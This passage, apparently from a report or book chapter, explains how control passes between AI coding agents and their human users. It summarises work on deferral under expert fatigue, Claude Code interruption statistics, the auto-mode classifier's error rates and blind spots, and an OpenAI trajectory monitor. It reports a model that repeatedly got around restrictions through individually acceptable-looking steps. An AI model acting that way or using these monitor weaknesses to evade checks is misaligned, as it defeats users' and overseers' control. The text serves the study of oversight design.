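If attention declines during a session, the decision to hand over should take this into account. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Their method passes case x to the expert at time t if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the machine:

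P(expert is right | x, t) ≥ P(machine is right | x)

Earlier methods usually leave out t. Mou and colleagues estimate it in two ways. One method learns a separate deferral rule for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network that also receives the expert's recent record, which the system can observe only for cases it has passed to the expert.

The researchers tested the method on images of everyday objects, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. The method raised the combined accuracy of expert and machine by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over a rule that ignored time. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the simulated radiologist's decline. Most of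 the benefit on the everyday images came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. Removing feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points when the expert followed that pattern.

These were separate classification problems rather than half-finished tasks, but the principle still applies to the invoice agent. If a tired clerk's chance of fixing a problem falls from 80 to 20 per cent, then under the earlier cost rule the agent would stop before the payment only if the chance of trouble were at least 10 per cent, instead of 2.5 per cent. The higher threshold doesn't mean the agent should pay, because it could hold the payment until the next morning or ask a colleague.

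Mou and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of the method. A system that rarely asks the expert cannot detect when the expert has recovered, and an employer could use the records of correct answers to monitor staff.

### How Claude Code and its users share control

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how often control passes between user and agent in ordinary use. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often. The paper counts interruptions by turn, which is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

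Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and an interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for these stops and interruptions, as classified by Claude itself from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

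| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
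| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code mostly stops on its own when it can identify a choice to be made or missing information, so these stops can't replace an outside monitor. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Published error rates

The classifier that replaces manual approval in Claude Code's "auto mode" checks one action at a time, using the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls as context. It doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier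 identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

When an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. The system hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Counting blocks is a crude way to accumulate evidence over a run. If false blocks were independent, 20 of them would take about 5,000 tool calls, and three in a row would be extremely rare. But false blocks are likely to cluster, because an agent may try several versions of the same harmless action.

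Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption. Neither figure measures how many of the blocks were justified. In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans, but its published test results covered only Claude Code.

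### A monitor that follows the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that is closer to the trajectory detectors discussed earlier. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it repeatedly found ways around restrictions, sometimes through steps that each looked acceptable. The company then added the monitor, which reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

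OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate or a missed-event rate. The model could also behave differently in a replay, so the comparison with the original runs is imprecise. OpenAI said the first version was deliberately cautious and it was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

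This monitor detects violated constraints, not novelty. The first Portuguese invoice would set off a novelty detector but violates no constraint. A constraint monitor could catch the agent that copies bank details to a mailing list in every run, if the firm's rules forbid sharing them. It could catch the altered-account run only if it had a relevant rule, such as a ban on changing bank details without a message from the supplier.

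When a constraint monitor pauses a run, it can identify a rule, and the user can often resolve the pause by confirming that the action was allowed. After a novelty alarm, however, the clerk has to judge whether an unusual run is acceptable, and the operator has to decide whether to add it to the baseline so that similar runs don't trigger the alarm again.
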